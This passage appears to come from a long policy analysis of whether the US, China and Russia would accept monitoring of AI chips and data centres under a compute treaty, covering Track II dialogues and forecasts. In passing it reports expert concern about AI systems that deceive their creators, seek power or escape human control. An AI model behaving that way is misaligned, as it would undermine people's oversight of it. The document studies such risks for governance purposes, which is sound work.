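| Letting outsiders rent monitored chips in member countries, with the option of a ban | Gives Russia something to lose |
| Members' spy agencies watching outsiders, which the draft encourages but doesn't require | Could find large sites but might miss small ones |
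| Trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans | Western countries already use these; Chinese sanctions would be new |
| An appeal to the UN Security Council | Russia can veto any action |
| Sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes, as a last resort | Could start a war with a nuclear power |

The draft cites the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents for using force, but unlike Russia, neither country had nuclear weapons. The drafters also concede that sanctions failed to stop North Korea. So a coalition facing Russia would in practice rely mainly on keeping chips away from it.

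Keeping AI chips from Russia would depend heavily on China. An analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware thinks Russia intends to build a "parallel technology bloc" with China, and a treaty would require China to deny chips to that partner. China has few to spare for now. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But even a few thousand chips, a small number for Huawei, would matter a great deal to Russia.

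Russia would also have an unusually good reason to join, because membership would let it legally buy the chips that sanctions now deny it. The United States might find this hard to accept, since it would have to relax controls it tightened over the invasion of Ukraine. The treaty's drafters expect the permanent members of the Security Council, including Russia, to join only if the treaty serves their security and economic interests.

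Russia might demand a seat on the Executive Council, which the draft allows to grow. But the draft requires every council member to consent to a surprise inspection, so Russia could then block any on its own territory, just as the United States and China could on theirs. That would make Russia's consent to the agreement less valuable.

### Can Russia be left until later?

The case for waiting to negotiate with Russia is that it can't make advanced AI chips, can't easily buy them, and does little frontier training. A chart by the writer Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, shows that as of August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models. Russia's view matters little if those two countries can't agree to monitor each other. If they can, they could cut off Russia's supply of chips and negotiate with it afterwards.

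There is also a case against waiting to include Russia, though no published assessment seems to develop it. As a nuclear power outside the agreement, Russia might host computing for others or use its UN Security Council veto to protect violators.

A foreign company that wanted to escape a limit could put its chips in Russia, which has plenty of energy, an advantage Putin promotes for data centres. The company would have to get the chips past a system that tracks new ones from the factory onwards, and it would have to trust Russia as a host. Kiselev says no global corporation wants to give Russian state agencies access to its clients' data, and the weights of a secret frontier model would be even more tempting to steal. A foreign government might get better guarantees than a company, but it would still have to trust Russia with its most valuable model.

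How much Russia's consent matters depends on where the cap is set. A site big enough to break a cap of 10^27 operations would be hard to hide, even in Russia. But 1,000 H100s could reach the MIRI treaty's cap of 10^24 in 29 days, and satellites can reliably find only sites with about ten times that many chips. Russia might well be able to gather 1,000 chips without any foreign partner, so a treaty this strict would eventually need either Russian consent or very good intelligence.

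Time has a similar effect. The MIRI drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years (100,000 ÷ 3^4). The treaty would try to slow this decline by banning the research behind it, but the ban wouldn't bind Russia if it stayed out. Keeping new chips away from Russia would therefore delay the problem, perhaps by several years, but not remove it.

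Russia's Security Council veto is a limited obstacle, because the United States and China don't need the council's permission to inspect each other's data centres, and the MIRI treaty would let members impose sanctions without the council's approval. Russia could still stop the council from making the rules binding on every country or from punishing a violator, including a third country that Russia wanted to protect. Such a veto would make enforcement look less legitimate, and some governments might refuse to take part.

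The two governments could also involve Russia early without giving it a veto. The draft lets the Executive Council invite other treaty members to join its debates and see sensitive information, but not to vote. This might soften the complaint about ready-made solutions, but Russia has held up a conference over the rights of observers and may not be content with observer status itself.

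## What have unofficial US-China dialogues said?

In unofficial dialogues, Chinese and Western experts have gone a little further on monitoring than the US or Chinese government has in public. They have asked for research into verification, and in one statement they said checks could eventually be done on AI chips. Most of their other recommendations are about testing AI models and communicating about risks.

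### How a dialogue turns into a text

In a typical Track II dialogue, an institution on each side picks a delegation of academics, former officials, think-tank staff and sometimes people from companies. The delegations meet in private for a few days, then publish whatever wording everyone can accept.

Two former US officials who take part in one of these dialogues discussed the value of such talks in a Brookings podcast, *From Geneva* (2026). One of them, David Edelman, said that participants explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Serving officials rarely have time for 100 hours of talks or a 50-page study, so they let outsiders do the work and then adopt some of it or none.

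This deniability makes the resulting texts hard to interpret. When a Chinese scholar endorses checks on AI chips, outsiders usually can't tell whether the scholar is testing the idea for officials in Beijing or just personally supports it.

Drafting by consensus also removes the most useful evidence about acceptance. If one delegation proposed inspections and the other refused, the final text would leave inspections out, just as it would if nobody had raised the subject.

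The signatories are also self-selected, since anyone who strongly objects can decline to sign. A joint statement therefore doesn't show what a defence ministry would accept, or even what most experts in either country think.

The Chinese participants in these unofficial dialogues often have ties to the state. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has signed three of the statements discussed below. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, among the signatories of the 2025 statement. However, neither Fu nor the academy can give foreigners access to a military data centre.

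Chinese signatures suggest that checks on AI chips aren't a taboo subject in China. Xue Lan and Yi Zeng both signed the 2024 statement that mentions such checks, and both were still speaking about AI safety at the US Capitol in April 2026. Two prominent signatories probably wouldn't keep speaking abroad if Beijing regarded such ideas as disloyal.

### From red lines to AI chips, and back

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the web page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

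At that first meeting, near Oxford, the scientists called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed more specific limits in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It would ban AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

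The organisers say that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented these red lines the next day. Officials risk little by showing enthusiasm to famous visitors. The organisers' account doesn't mention any discussion of inspections.

Monitoring appears most clearly in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which came out of the third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024. The signatories asked governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for independent research into verification, with funding growing to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development. They also described, in roughly three stages, what the results might be used for.

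At first, states would check AI developers' claims, such as that their test results are genuine and their promised safeguards are in place. Later, states may be able to verify each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. Eventually, comprehensive verification could combine independent audits, software such as audit trails, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

The second stage corresponds to the second level of monitoring, declarations, except that governments would declare training runs instead of stocks of chips. The third stage is harder to place because the signatories didn't specify what a mechanism on a chip would do. It might only report the chip's location, which is fairly unintrusive, or it might keep records of what the chip computes, which is the most intrusive level. The signatories also wanted auditors to have access to developers' staff, systems and records,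 but under each state's domestic regulation. They didn't propose that China and the United States inspect each other's sites.

The signatories said that governments *should* fund the research, but only that states *could* use the results on each other. The statement makes no recommendation about when, or whether, any country should accept such monitoring, so someone who thought China should never let its chips report to foreigners could have signed it without contradicting that view.

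Participants went further on enforcement. They suggested an international body that would bring together national safety authorities and, over time, might use verification methods to check that countries were enforcing safety rules at home. Countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance, which would give a government a commercial reason to accept monitoring even if it didn't care much about the risks. But the Chinese government could see this as another form of American export controls unless China had an equal say in the standards.

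The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025 and focused on AI systems that deceive people or escape their control. The scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. These red lines concern what AI systems do. To check that a model doesn't deceive its users, testers need access to the model or to records of its behaviour, which counting chips doesn't provide.

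So the Shanghai proposal most naturally fits outside testing of models, which is not one of the seven levels of monitoring. Dong proposed something similar a year later. Under either proposal, anyone worried about an undeclared model would still have to look for the chips running it.

China's Ministry of State Security warned about backdoors in foreign chips the day before the Shanghai dialogue opened. The warning may also have made it harder for Chinese scientists to endorse new reporting features on AI chips, though there is no evidence that it affected the wording.

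The fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, was about cyberattacks and biological misuse. According to Tsinghua University's summary, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that within a year, people outside government with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now. Their priorities included protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening safeguards on leading models and getting better at evaluating them. The summary doesn't list monitoring of chips or data centres as a priority.

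This is easier for rivals to agree on than a limit on training, where each side mainly fears that the other will cheat. Neither government wants criminals to be able to shut down a power grid, and each can do a lot to prevent that by regulating its own companies.

### The November 2026 verification paper

The Safe AI Forum also published the fullest joint treatment of the subject, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, in November 2026. Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation to explore the possibilities and limits of verification between the two countries. It is a research paper by twelve named people, not a consensus statement, so they can discuss an option without calling on anyone to adopt it.

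Unofficial US-China dialogues begin with the question of what to verify. Nobody can check a goal like "develop AI safely", so negotiators would have to turn it into concrete claims that can be checked. How intrusive the monitoring needs to be depends heavily on which claims they choose.

Suppose two countries want to prevent any training run above 10^26 operations (this example is not from the paper). A site with 1,000 H100 chips, running at 40% of peak speed, would need about eight years to reach that limit. Its owner would only have to show that the site has 1,000 chips and no fast connection to another site, which an inspector could check by counting chips and looking at cables. A site with 100,000 of these chips could reach the limit in 29 days, so its owner would also have to show something about what the chips were doing. A well-written agreement could therefore spare most sites the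 more intrusive checks.

Shih and colleagues then discuss three approaches to verifying such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by their names, the approaches differ in what the other side has to rely on. Oversight would rely on people and institutions, such as an auditor who reads the training logs and questions staff. Proof would rely on evidence that a sceptic can check without trusting its supplier, such as the data fingerprints in the shared data centre that Harack and colleagues designed. Infrastructure would rely on the chips and the equipment around them, such as taps on network cables.

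If that reading is right, each approach faces a different objection. Chinese experts have said they would reject oversight under rules that Washington writes alone. A proof can be trusted only if the machine that recorded the data can be trusted. Checks built into infrastructure raise the same fear of backdoors that Chinese regulators voiced about Nvidia's H20.

The authors describe the approaches as complementary. This could make acceptance harder, because a government might have to agree to all three at once. It could instead let a government trade one for another, such as more devices for fewer visits, if each method is good enough to replace part of another.

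The paper also covers how to research and develop verification that both countries trust. This may be its most practical subject, because jointly built devices are the most likely way to ease the fear of backdoors.

The authors are cautious about whether any arrangement would be acceptable, and they call for more research and official engagement. Both positions carry some weight because the authors presumably want verification to succeed and have a good idea of what the other side objects to. They would also be among the people most likely to know of a scheme that both governments would obviously accept, and they don't claim to have one.

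The paper is also mainly about the future. It is presented as preparation for more capable AI systems, which "may require more ambitious approaches to managing risk", and it leaves open whether today's systems justify intrusive measures.

The three approaches closely resemble the audits, software and hardware in the Venice statement two years earlier. That may be because some of the same people worked on both, including Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, who signed the statement and co-wrote the paper. The research agenda has become more detailed since 2024, but hardware checks are still a subject for research.

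*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the same month, has a similar order of priorities. In its list of practical mechanisms for cooperation, verification starts with reviewing companies' safety commitments and compliance records, followed by the behaviour of models and systems. At the third level, the report suggests that countries "explore" technical methods, including privacy-preserving audits and hardware attestation, in which a chip provides evidence of its identity or of the software it is running.

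### Two dialogues that leave monitoring out

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) draws on these talks. It consists of separate essays by researchers from the Tsinghua side, so it isn't a joint statement with the Americans.

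In the opening essay, Xiao Qian again recommends exchanges on AI incidents and safety testing, along with confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber stability. Xiao doesn't mention the monitoring of chips or data centres.

Sun Chenghao writes in an essay that problems with verification and a lack of trust make US-China talks harder. Sun also expects mutual transparency to be difficult in the near term, because nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are so sensitive. Sun proposes building on principles the two countries already share and cooperating in less sensitive areas, such as assessing risks and using AI to forecast disasters.

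This is sensible advice for keeping a dialogue going, but it means choosing subjects that require no inspections. The main success Sun builds on, the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Xi and Biden that humans should control nuclear weapons, included no inspections either. Participants could follow this advice for years and reach several useful agreements, yet learn almost nothing about whether either government would accept monitoring.

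On the American side, Edelman reports hearing calls at a UN conference in Geneva for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. He calls the idea powerful and clear, but doubts that a single organisation could address every concern about AI. International bodies may be slower than national governments, which already struggle to keep up. AI also came mostly from private companies, so states don't have the monopoly on it that they have on nuclear weapons. Neither objection rules out inspections between two countries. Edelman and his colleague Ryan Hass didn't discuss monitoring chips or sites.

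The second dialogue covers the digital economy. Former officials, academics and industry representatives from the United States and China met in Beijing in October 2025 for its eighth round and agreed on a long list of recommendations. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) has whole sections on semiconductors and AI, but contains no proposal to monitor AI chips or data centres.

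On AI safety, the participants thought compatible evaluation methods were a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards. They also wanted leading laboratories and safety experts from both countries to discuss "loss of control" scenarios in a high-level forum protected from other disputes.

Three of their other recommendations bear indirectly on monitoring. One is that neither country carry out cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres. Through monitoring, a rival learns where the data centres are and perhaps how to disrupt them, so a believable promise not to attack them would make monitoring less dangerous. But such a promise is difficult to trust because cyberattacks are often hard to trace, and a country that broke it would still know the other's weak points long afterwards.

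The participants also suggested that both governments consider using technology to trace supply chains. This is the closest the agreement comes to tracking chips, but its aim was to speed up customs clearance and lower compliance costs for civilian goods, including semiconductors and rare earths. Tracing would cover goods that each country wants from the other, since the United States needs Chinese rare earths and China wants American chips. Chinese participants, including the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, endorsed the suggestion only three months after the dispute over the H20. Their support fits the idea that Chinese objections depend heavily on whether China gets anything in return, though it is weak evidence because tracing goods for customs is different from accepting inspections.

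In the third recommendation, on future 6G mobile networks, the American and Chinese delegations jointly called for technical safeguards to stop suppliers from secretly extracting data or degrading a network's performance. Monitoring devices in data centres raise the same worries.

Participants in the digital economy dialogue called rebuilding trust "the primary prerequisite" for cooperation, but Edelman says the Brookings-Tsinghua talks have rested on "mutual interest" and not on trust. If trust has to come first, monitoring must wait until relations improve, and by then the countries might need it less. Both dialogues continued through several years of bad relations, which supports Edelman's view at least for talks, but letting in inspectors is a much bigger step.

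| Text | What it supports checking | Closest level of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Venice statement, 2024 (IDAIS) | Developers' safety claims first, other states' training runs later | Declarations; features on chips "eventually" |
| Shanghai statement, 2025 | Whether AI systems cross agreed red lines | None; points to tests of models |
| London declaration, 2026, as summarised by Tsinghua University | Models' potential for cyber and biological misuse | None mentioned |
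| Shih and colleagues, 2026 | Concrete claims, through oversight, proof or infrastructure | Discussed as a subject for more research |
| Essays by Xiao and Sun in Xiao and colleagues, 2026 | Safety testing and risk assessment | None |
| Digital economy agreement, 2025 (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations) | Safety evaluations; supply chains | None |

### Is verification research a safe subject?

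Two academic studies from 2025 take a different approach from the dialogues and examine what the United States and China could usefully discuss or work on together. Only one deals directly with verification.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared more than 40 US and Chinese policy and corporate documents in their original languages. They looked for overlap in the risks each side worries about and in how each wants to govern AI, and found common ground on subjects such as the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems.

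This method's results don't depend on who accepted an invitation to a conference, because it uses documents that governments and companies were willing to publish under their own names. But similar wording can hide real differences. The digital economy participants noted that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", and doesn't match American usage neatly. "Transparency" is also ambiguous, since a government that requires companies to explain their algorithms to its own regulators hasn't shown any willingness to explain them to a foreign power. All eight authors gave affiliations outside China or described themselves as independent, so the study is an outside reading of Chinese documents.

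In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assess areas of safety research by the risk that cooperation could help a rival build more dangerous AI, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do damage. They conclude that shared protocols and research on verification mechanisms may be suitable areas for cooperation.

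A government could approve research on network taps and refuse their installation without contradicting itself. Engineers can design a tap and attack it in a laboratory without going near a real frontier model, but an installed tap would copy traffic from real work.

The research still has some value as a test of attitudes. Letting engineers join such a project means accepting a small risk, and a government that forbids even this is fairly clearly unwilling to accept monitoring. So far the evidence consists of papers and statements by people who already favour the idea, and they are a smaller group than the number of texts suggests. Siddiqui worked on both studies and the November 2026 paper, and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. Jeffrey Ding and Sören Mindermann each worked on one of the studies and on the 2026 paper. Ben Harack, who led one of the main technical studies of verification,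 co-wrote the study with Bucknall. On the Chinese side, Lu Chuanying contributed to both the 2026 paper and the Tsinghua report. A serving official from either country endorsing a joint test at a real data centre would be stronger evidence than another statement from the same group.

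## What probabilities have forecasters given?

A few forecasters have estimated the probability of an AI agreement between the United States and China. The most explicit early estimate was about 40%, but only if concern about AI has already become extreme. Small groups on forecasting websites have recently given probabilities between 9% and 26% for some kind of agreement by about the end of the decade. None of these forecasts covers Russia, and none directly addresses whether a government would let foreigners monitor its chips or data centres.

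### Oliver Guest's 40%

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, estimated the chances of an agreement he called CHARTS. It would prohibit training runs that were likely to produce powerful AI with aims its developers did not intend. Because nobody can directly observe whether a run is likely to do this, the agreement would rely on proxies, such as the size of the run or the use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It would use features on the chips, on-site inspections and dedicated institutions to check compliance, and members might also have to stop selling AI chips to non-members. Governments that joined would therefore be accepting several of the more intrusive kinds of monitoring together.

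Guest didn't think either country would agree to this in the political climate of 2023. He thought it would take what he called a "risk awareness moment", after which the people who matter are so concerned about extreme AI risk that "extreme measures to reduce these risks become possible, though not inevitable". He preferred this term to the more common "warning shot" because it doesn't assume any particular cause. The moment could follow an accident or a speech by an influential person, and concern could also build up slowly.

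He thought it about 90% likely that CHARTS would need such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and about 60% likely that it would need one among the general public too. One worried country might be enough, because it could offer the other something in return for joining.

The forecast assumes more than this minimum. It assumes that policy elites and the public in both countries have had their risk awareness moments, and that there is a strong advocacy effort, with at least ten people from a field that then had about 100 working full time on securing the agreement. These advocates would have to be willing to lose some credibility, as campaigners did with "Slaughterbots", a campaign against autonomous weapons that some people in the US government reportedly found sensationalist.

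Given all that, Guest pictured the agreement coming about in two steps:

1. The United States and some of its allies informally agree on what they want from China. He put this at 60%.
2. If they do, serious negotiations start between that group and China. He put this at 70%.

Multiplying them gives 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which he rounded to 40%.

"Serious" here means that every party is negotiating in good faith and wants an agreement so badly that they would eventually reach one, unless a catastrophe or some other point of no return came first. The talks in 2026 don't obviously meet that standard. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, for instance, describes the kind of dialogue it recommends as "not a negotiation at all".

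CHARTS includes inspections, so the two countries would have to accept inspectors if they signed it. Under Guest's assumptions, the chance that both would eventually accept intrusive monitoring is therefore at least 42%. It could be much higher, because two governments willing to admit inspectors could still fail to agree on something else.

The other 58% covers two kinds of failure. In 40% of cases, the United States and its allies never agree on what to propose. In 18% (0.6 × 0.3), they agree among themselves but fail to get serious talks going with China. If Guest's numbers are taken literally, more than two-thirds of the failures happen before China has received an offer. Beijing's consent is then only part of the problem, although one of his reasons for doubting that the United States and its allies would agree was that Western governments might not trust China to comply.

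Guest considers unwillingness to be monitored in both steps but doesn't give it a separate probability in either. For the first, he lists the burden of "complying with intrusive verification" among the things that might put off the United States and its allies. For the second, his example of a bargaining failure is that a country might refuse adequate verification.

Guest's 60% and 70% estimates come from introspection. He looked for a reference class, meaning a set of past cases that would show how often proposed agreements between countries actually happen, but didn't find a good one. He was more than 90% confident that no good dataset on the subject existed. (He did find reference classes for how long negotiations take, and used them to estimate about four years from the risk awareness moments to a signed agreement.) So the 40% is one careful person's judgement. Lowering both estimates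 by ten percentage points would give 30%, and raising both by ten would give 56%. I doubt anyone can reliably tell a 60% chance from a 50% chance for an event with no precedents.

### Has the risk awareness moment already happened?

Guest left open how likely the risk awareness moments were. A follow-up report, written later in 2023 under the Bristol AI Safety Centre, tried to estimate this, but only for policy elites, because its author found the evidence on public opinion too thin, particularly for China.

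The report gives a 44% chance that American policy elites were already having their risk awareness moment in 2023. The evidence for this included AI leaders voicing their worries to Congress, and the main evidence against it was Washington's limited appetite for extreme precautions. For China, the report gives 54% in its summary and 57% in its main text, without explaining the difference. It also gives a 60% chance of a risk awareness moment by 2026, based mostly on American trends.

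This forecast and Guest's don't match closely enough to be combined reliably. Multiplying a 60% chance that the moment arrives by a 40% chance of serious negotiations once it has would give 24%.

Guest's 40% applies only if both countries have risk awareness moments, among the public as well as elites, and the advocacy campaign takes place. The Bristol 60% covers elites only and assumes no campaign. It could be the total chance by 2026, or the chance by 2026 if the moment hadn't already come in 2023. On the second reading, the total is about 78% (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.6), and the product rises from 24% to 31%. But Guest was only about 70% confident that Chinese elites would follow American ones within a year. Including that step lowers the 24% to 17%, and requiring the public to be alarmed as well would lower it further.

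The two authors also seem to mean different things by "risk awareness moment". Guest wrote in 2023 that the relevant audiences had not yet had theirs, while the Bristol author, writing in similar circumstances, thought the odds that they had were about even. If the Bristol author used a less demanding standard, a moment that meets it is less likely to lead to serious negotiations than Guest's 40% suggests. Neither author gave a test for whether such a moment has happened, so even now, near the end of 2026, people can still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

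The Bristol report concluded that there was at least a 40% chance of having enough time to put CHARTS in place before it stopped being useful. This is a different estimate from Guest's 40%, and multiplying the two would be a mistake because the Bristol figure already depends on when the risk awareness moment comes. The Bristol figure also relies on a review of AI timelines with a median of 2045 for "transformative" AI, which the report defines as AI that could push global economic growth above 20% a year.

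That median now looks late. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 national security practitioners when AI would match human knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and the median answer was 2032. That is a different milestone from transformative AI, but it leaves much less time to set up monitoring. If a risk awareness moment came in 2026, followed by Guest's four years of negotiation and the six to twelve months the Bristol author allowed for setting up checks, the first working inspections would begin in about 2031.

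### What the forecasting websites say

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit probabilities for future events, which it combines into a community forecast. Its question *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks about a treaty "signed by the US and China" before various years. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) describes the treaty in the same way but requires both countries to be party to it. The Metaculus question list *Forecasting AI Futures* gives later probabilities for both.

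| Question | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by both (Metaculus) | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Signed by both (Metaculus) | October 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Both are party (Metaculus) | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both are party (Metaculus) | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both are party (Metaculus) | October 2025 | 16% | 25% | – |

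The signing question had only 19 forecasters in January 2025 and 26 that October, and the other question had only 22. A few newcomers can change the result in groups this small, so the drop from 35% to 26% may not mean that anyone changed their mind. But forecasts fell on both questions, which is mild evidence of growing pessimism during 2025.

The gap between signing and being party to a treaty makes sense because a signature usually doesn't bind a country until it ratifies, and the US Senate could block ratification. The October 2025 figures imply roughly a 60% chance (16 ÷ 26) that a treaty signed before 2030 would also bind both countries by then. The ratio for 2035 is almost the same (25 ÷ 40), even though the two governments would have had years longer to ratify. The forecasters may expect some treaties never to take effect for both countries, or the similarity may only reflect different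 people answering each question.

Because both questions use the word "or", a treaty could count without showing that governments accept monitoring. One that *controls* AI development without letting anyone check would fit the description. So, it seems, would one in which each government monitors its own companies and sends the other a report. Signing a treaty with foreign inspections would at least show consent on paper, which is why Guest's 42% works as a minimum. The 26% doesn't work as one, because an unknown share of it belongs to treaties that nobody could verify from outside.

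In June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus, a larger group than the one behind the 26% forecast, gave a 9% chance to "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029". The earlier deadline explains only part of the difference. If the chance of an agreement were the same every month, 9% by the start of 2029 would become about 12% by the start of 2030. The remaining difference may be because a limit on frontier development is harder to agree on than a treaty that only "controls or monitors" it. However, the Metaculus question also counts agreements that aren't treaties, which makes it easier to satisfy in that respect.

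The 9% is probably the best single estimate on these websites of the chance that a limit is coming soon, but it predates the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July and the Shenzhen summit in November. It also doesn't cover verification.

In June 2026, 106 forecasters on the same website gave about a 40% chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity at all before 2050. The smaller group had given a 50% chance to a signed treaty with China by 2040. If both forecasts are roughly right, a good part of that 50% must be treaties that don't restrict American computing capacity. Those treaties would need much less monitoring than the ones most researchers have designed.

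Events have hardly tested these forecasts so far. Forecasters gave a 1% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty by 2025, and they weren't. A group of 11 on Metaculus also gave a 1% chance of a US-China AI treaty if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and they were right too. These results show that the forecasters were being sensible, but provide little evidence about whether their figures for 2030 or 2035 are accurate.

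Manifold, where people bet with play money, has a market called *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, which covers the most advanced AI. In March 2026 it gave a 23% chance of a moratorium by the end of 2033, but it had only nine traders, so the estimate deserves very little weight. The market could also resolve "yes" without all three countries accepting monitoring. Its rules require real enforcement, but that could mean sanctions or chip controls instead of inspections. They also don't require China to take part. A coalition led by the United States could adopt the moratorium and threaten countries that stayed out, and the market would still resolve "yes" if China had refused everything.

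A two-day workshop in 2023 came closer to describing consent. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, held it for about 20 forecasters and subject experts. In one of their scenarios for 2030, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians on several continents. The United States then leads the world towards a treaty that bans training runs above roughly 10^28 operations and provides for central tracking of chips, monitoring of what they are doing and remote shutdown. China resists at first, but complies because its access to chips depends on joining.

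The workshop's account of this scenario doesn't include a probability. In the scenario, Chinese companies are at least five years behind and haven't trained a model as good as GPT-4. But McGuire estimates that the real gap in 2026 was about eight months, and China was making many of its own chips, so the same offer would get less from China in return.

### What surveys of experts add

Surveys can reach people who would not use a forecasting website, including some who might have to approve inspections. Two large surveys appeared in 2026.

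The Council on Foreign Relations asked the question closest to this subject in its questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*. It asked how likely it was that a treaty on frontier AI would be in force by 2035 with binding obligations and "a verification or enforcement mechanism beyond voluntary reporting", and gave the nuclear inspection system as an example. Respondents chose from five answers ranging from "very unlikely" to "very likely", terms that people interpret differently. The question doesn't specify which countries must join, so a treaty among European countries might count. A treaty with penalties but no inspections would also count, because the question requires only verification or enforcement.

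The survey ran from 30 April to 16 June 2026 and got 362 responses. Brandt and Segal don't discuss the answers to that question in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, but they report that more than 80% of respondents expected AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. The median score was 29 on a scale where 100 means that all major countries follow common rules with enforcement.

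Respondents also thought that if a binding multilateral framework did emerge, an agreement between the United States and China would most likely have driven it. This answer concerns how a framework might come about, not how likely one is. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal call such an agreement "a dim prospect", but that is their own comment rather than a survey result. The article also says that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. However, the survey asked how much various events would shift governance if they happened, not which was most likely to shift it.

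CFR recruited the survey's respondents from its own members and from partner institutes abroad. Of those who gave a location, 84% were in North America and 3%, or about seven people, were in East Asia and the Pacific. The survey is therefore a decent guide to what the American foreign policy establishment expects, but it is nearly useless for judging what Chinese officials would accept.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 people closer to the decision, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Two of the four authors are from the Forecasting Research Institute. Sixty-one percent of respondents thought the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. Most of those who wrote in their own answer supported the idea with conditions, and some doubted that anyone could enforce such agreements.

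That is more support than one might expect from people with this background, but it is for what Washington *should* do, and it concerns weapons rather than data centres. The same respondents had less faith in international coordination than in any other measure against catastrophic risks, with 44% rating it effective. They had much more faith in testing and technical safeguards, which a government can arrange without anyone else's consent.

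The survey might be more useful for making Guest's idea measurable. Its median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. Among the 56 people who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept. Repeating these questions every year, alongside a Chinese counterpart survey, would at least let people check the claim that "concern is now very high among policy elites".

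The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts and successful forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a wave with questions on subjects such as AI's overall effect on society and when human-level AI might arrive. Such a panel would be a natural place to ask about monitoring.

### A question that would ask about consent

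A forecast about a treaty can't separate willingness to be monitored from everything else that has to go right. A better question would start from an offer and ask only about the reply. It might read like this:

> Suppose that before 1 January 2030 the US or Chinese government publicly offers to let international inspectors, or inspectors from the other country, into at least three of its own data centres that each have more than 10,000 AI chips, in return for the same access. Will the other government accept within 12 months?

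A government would count as accepting if it named at least three sites and a date for the first visit, or if it let the first visit go ahead. It wouldn't need to sign or ratify anything. Agreeing to talks wouldn't count, nor would an incident hotline, joint testing of models, or location tracking that a company accepts as a condition of buying chips. If nobody made an offer, the question would be void.

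The threshold is 10,000 chips because satellites can already find sites of about that size, so a refusal would have less to do with hiding the data centres' locations than with what inspectors might see inside. Forecasters should give a separate probability for each country as the one receiving the offer. Asking the same question with location reports or devices on network cables instead of inspectors would show how much acceptance depends on the kind of monitoring. Military sites would need a separate question, which would presumably get a much lower probability.

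Forecasters could also estimate how likely the United States is to make the offer. If they gave a 10% chance of an American offer and a 60% chance that China would accept it (both figures are invented), the main obstacle would be the low chance of an offer rather than the risk of a Chinese refusal.

This design has its own flaw: an offer would tend to come when a "yes" was already likely, because diplomats usually sound each other out in private before their governments offer anything in public. The 60% would therefore apply only if Washington had made the offer, and would not measure Beijing's attitude today. Governments also sometimes make offers they expect the other side to refuse, just to look cooperative. Requiring the government making the offer to name its own sites as well would screen out the least serious of these. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of possible forecasting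 questions, uses a "resolution council" to decide outcomes that are hard to determine, and a small panel could do the same for offers that were only half serious.

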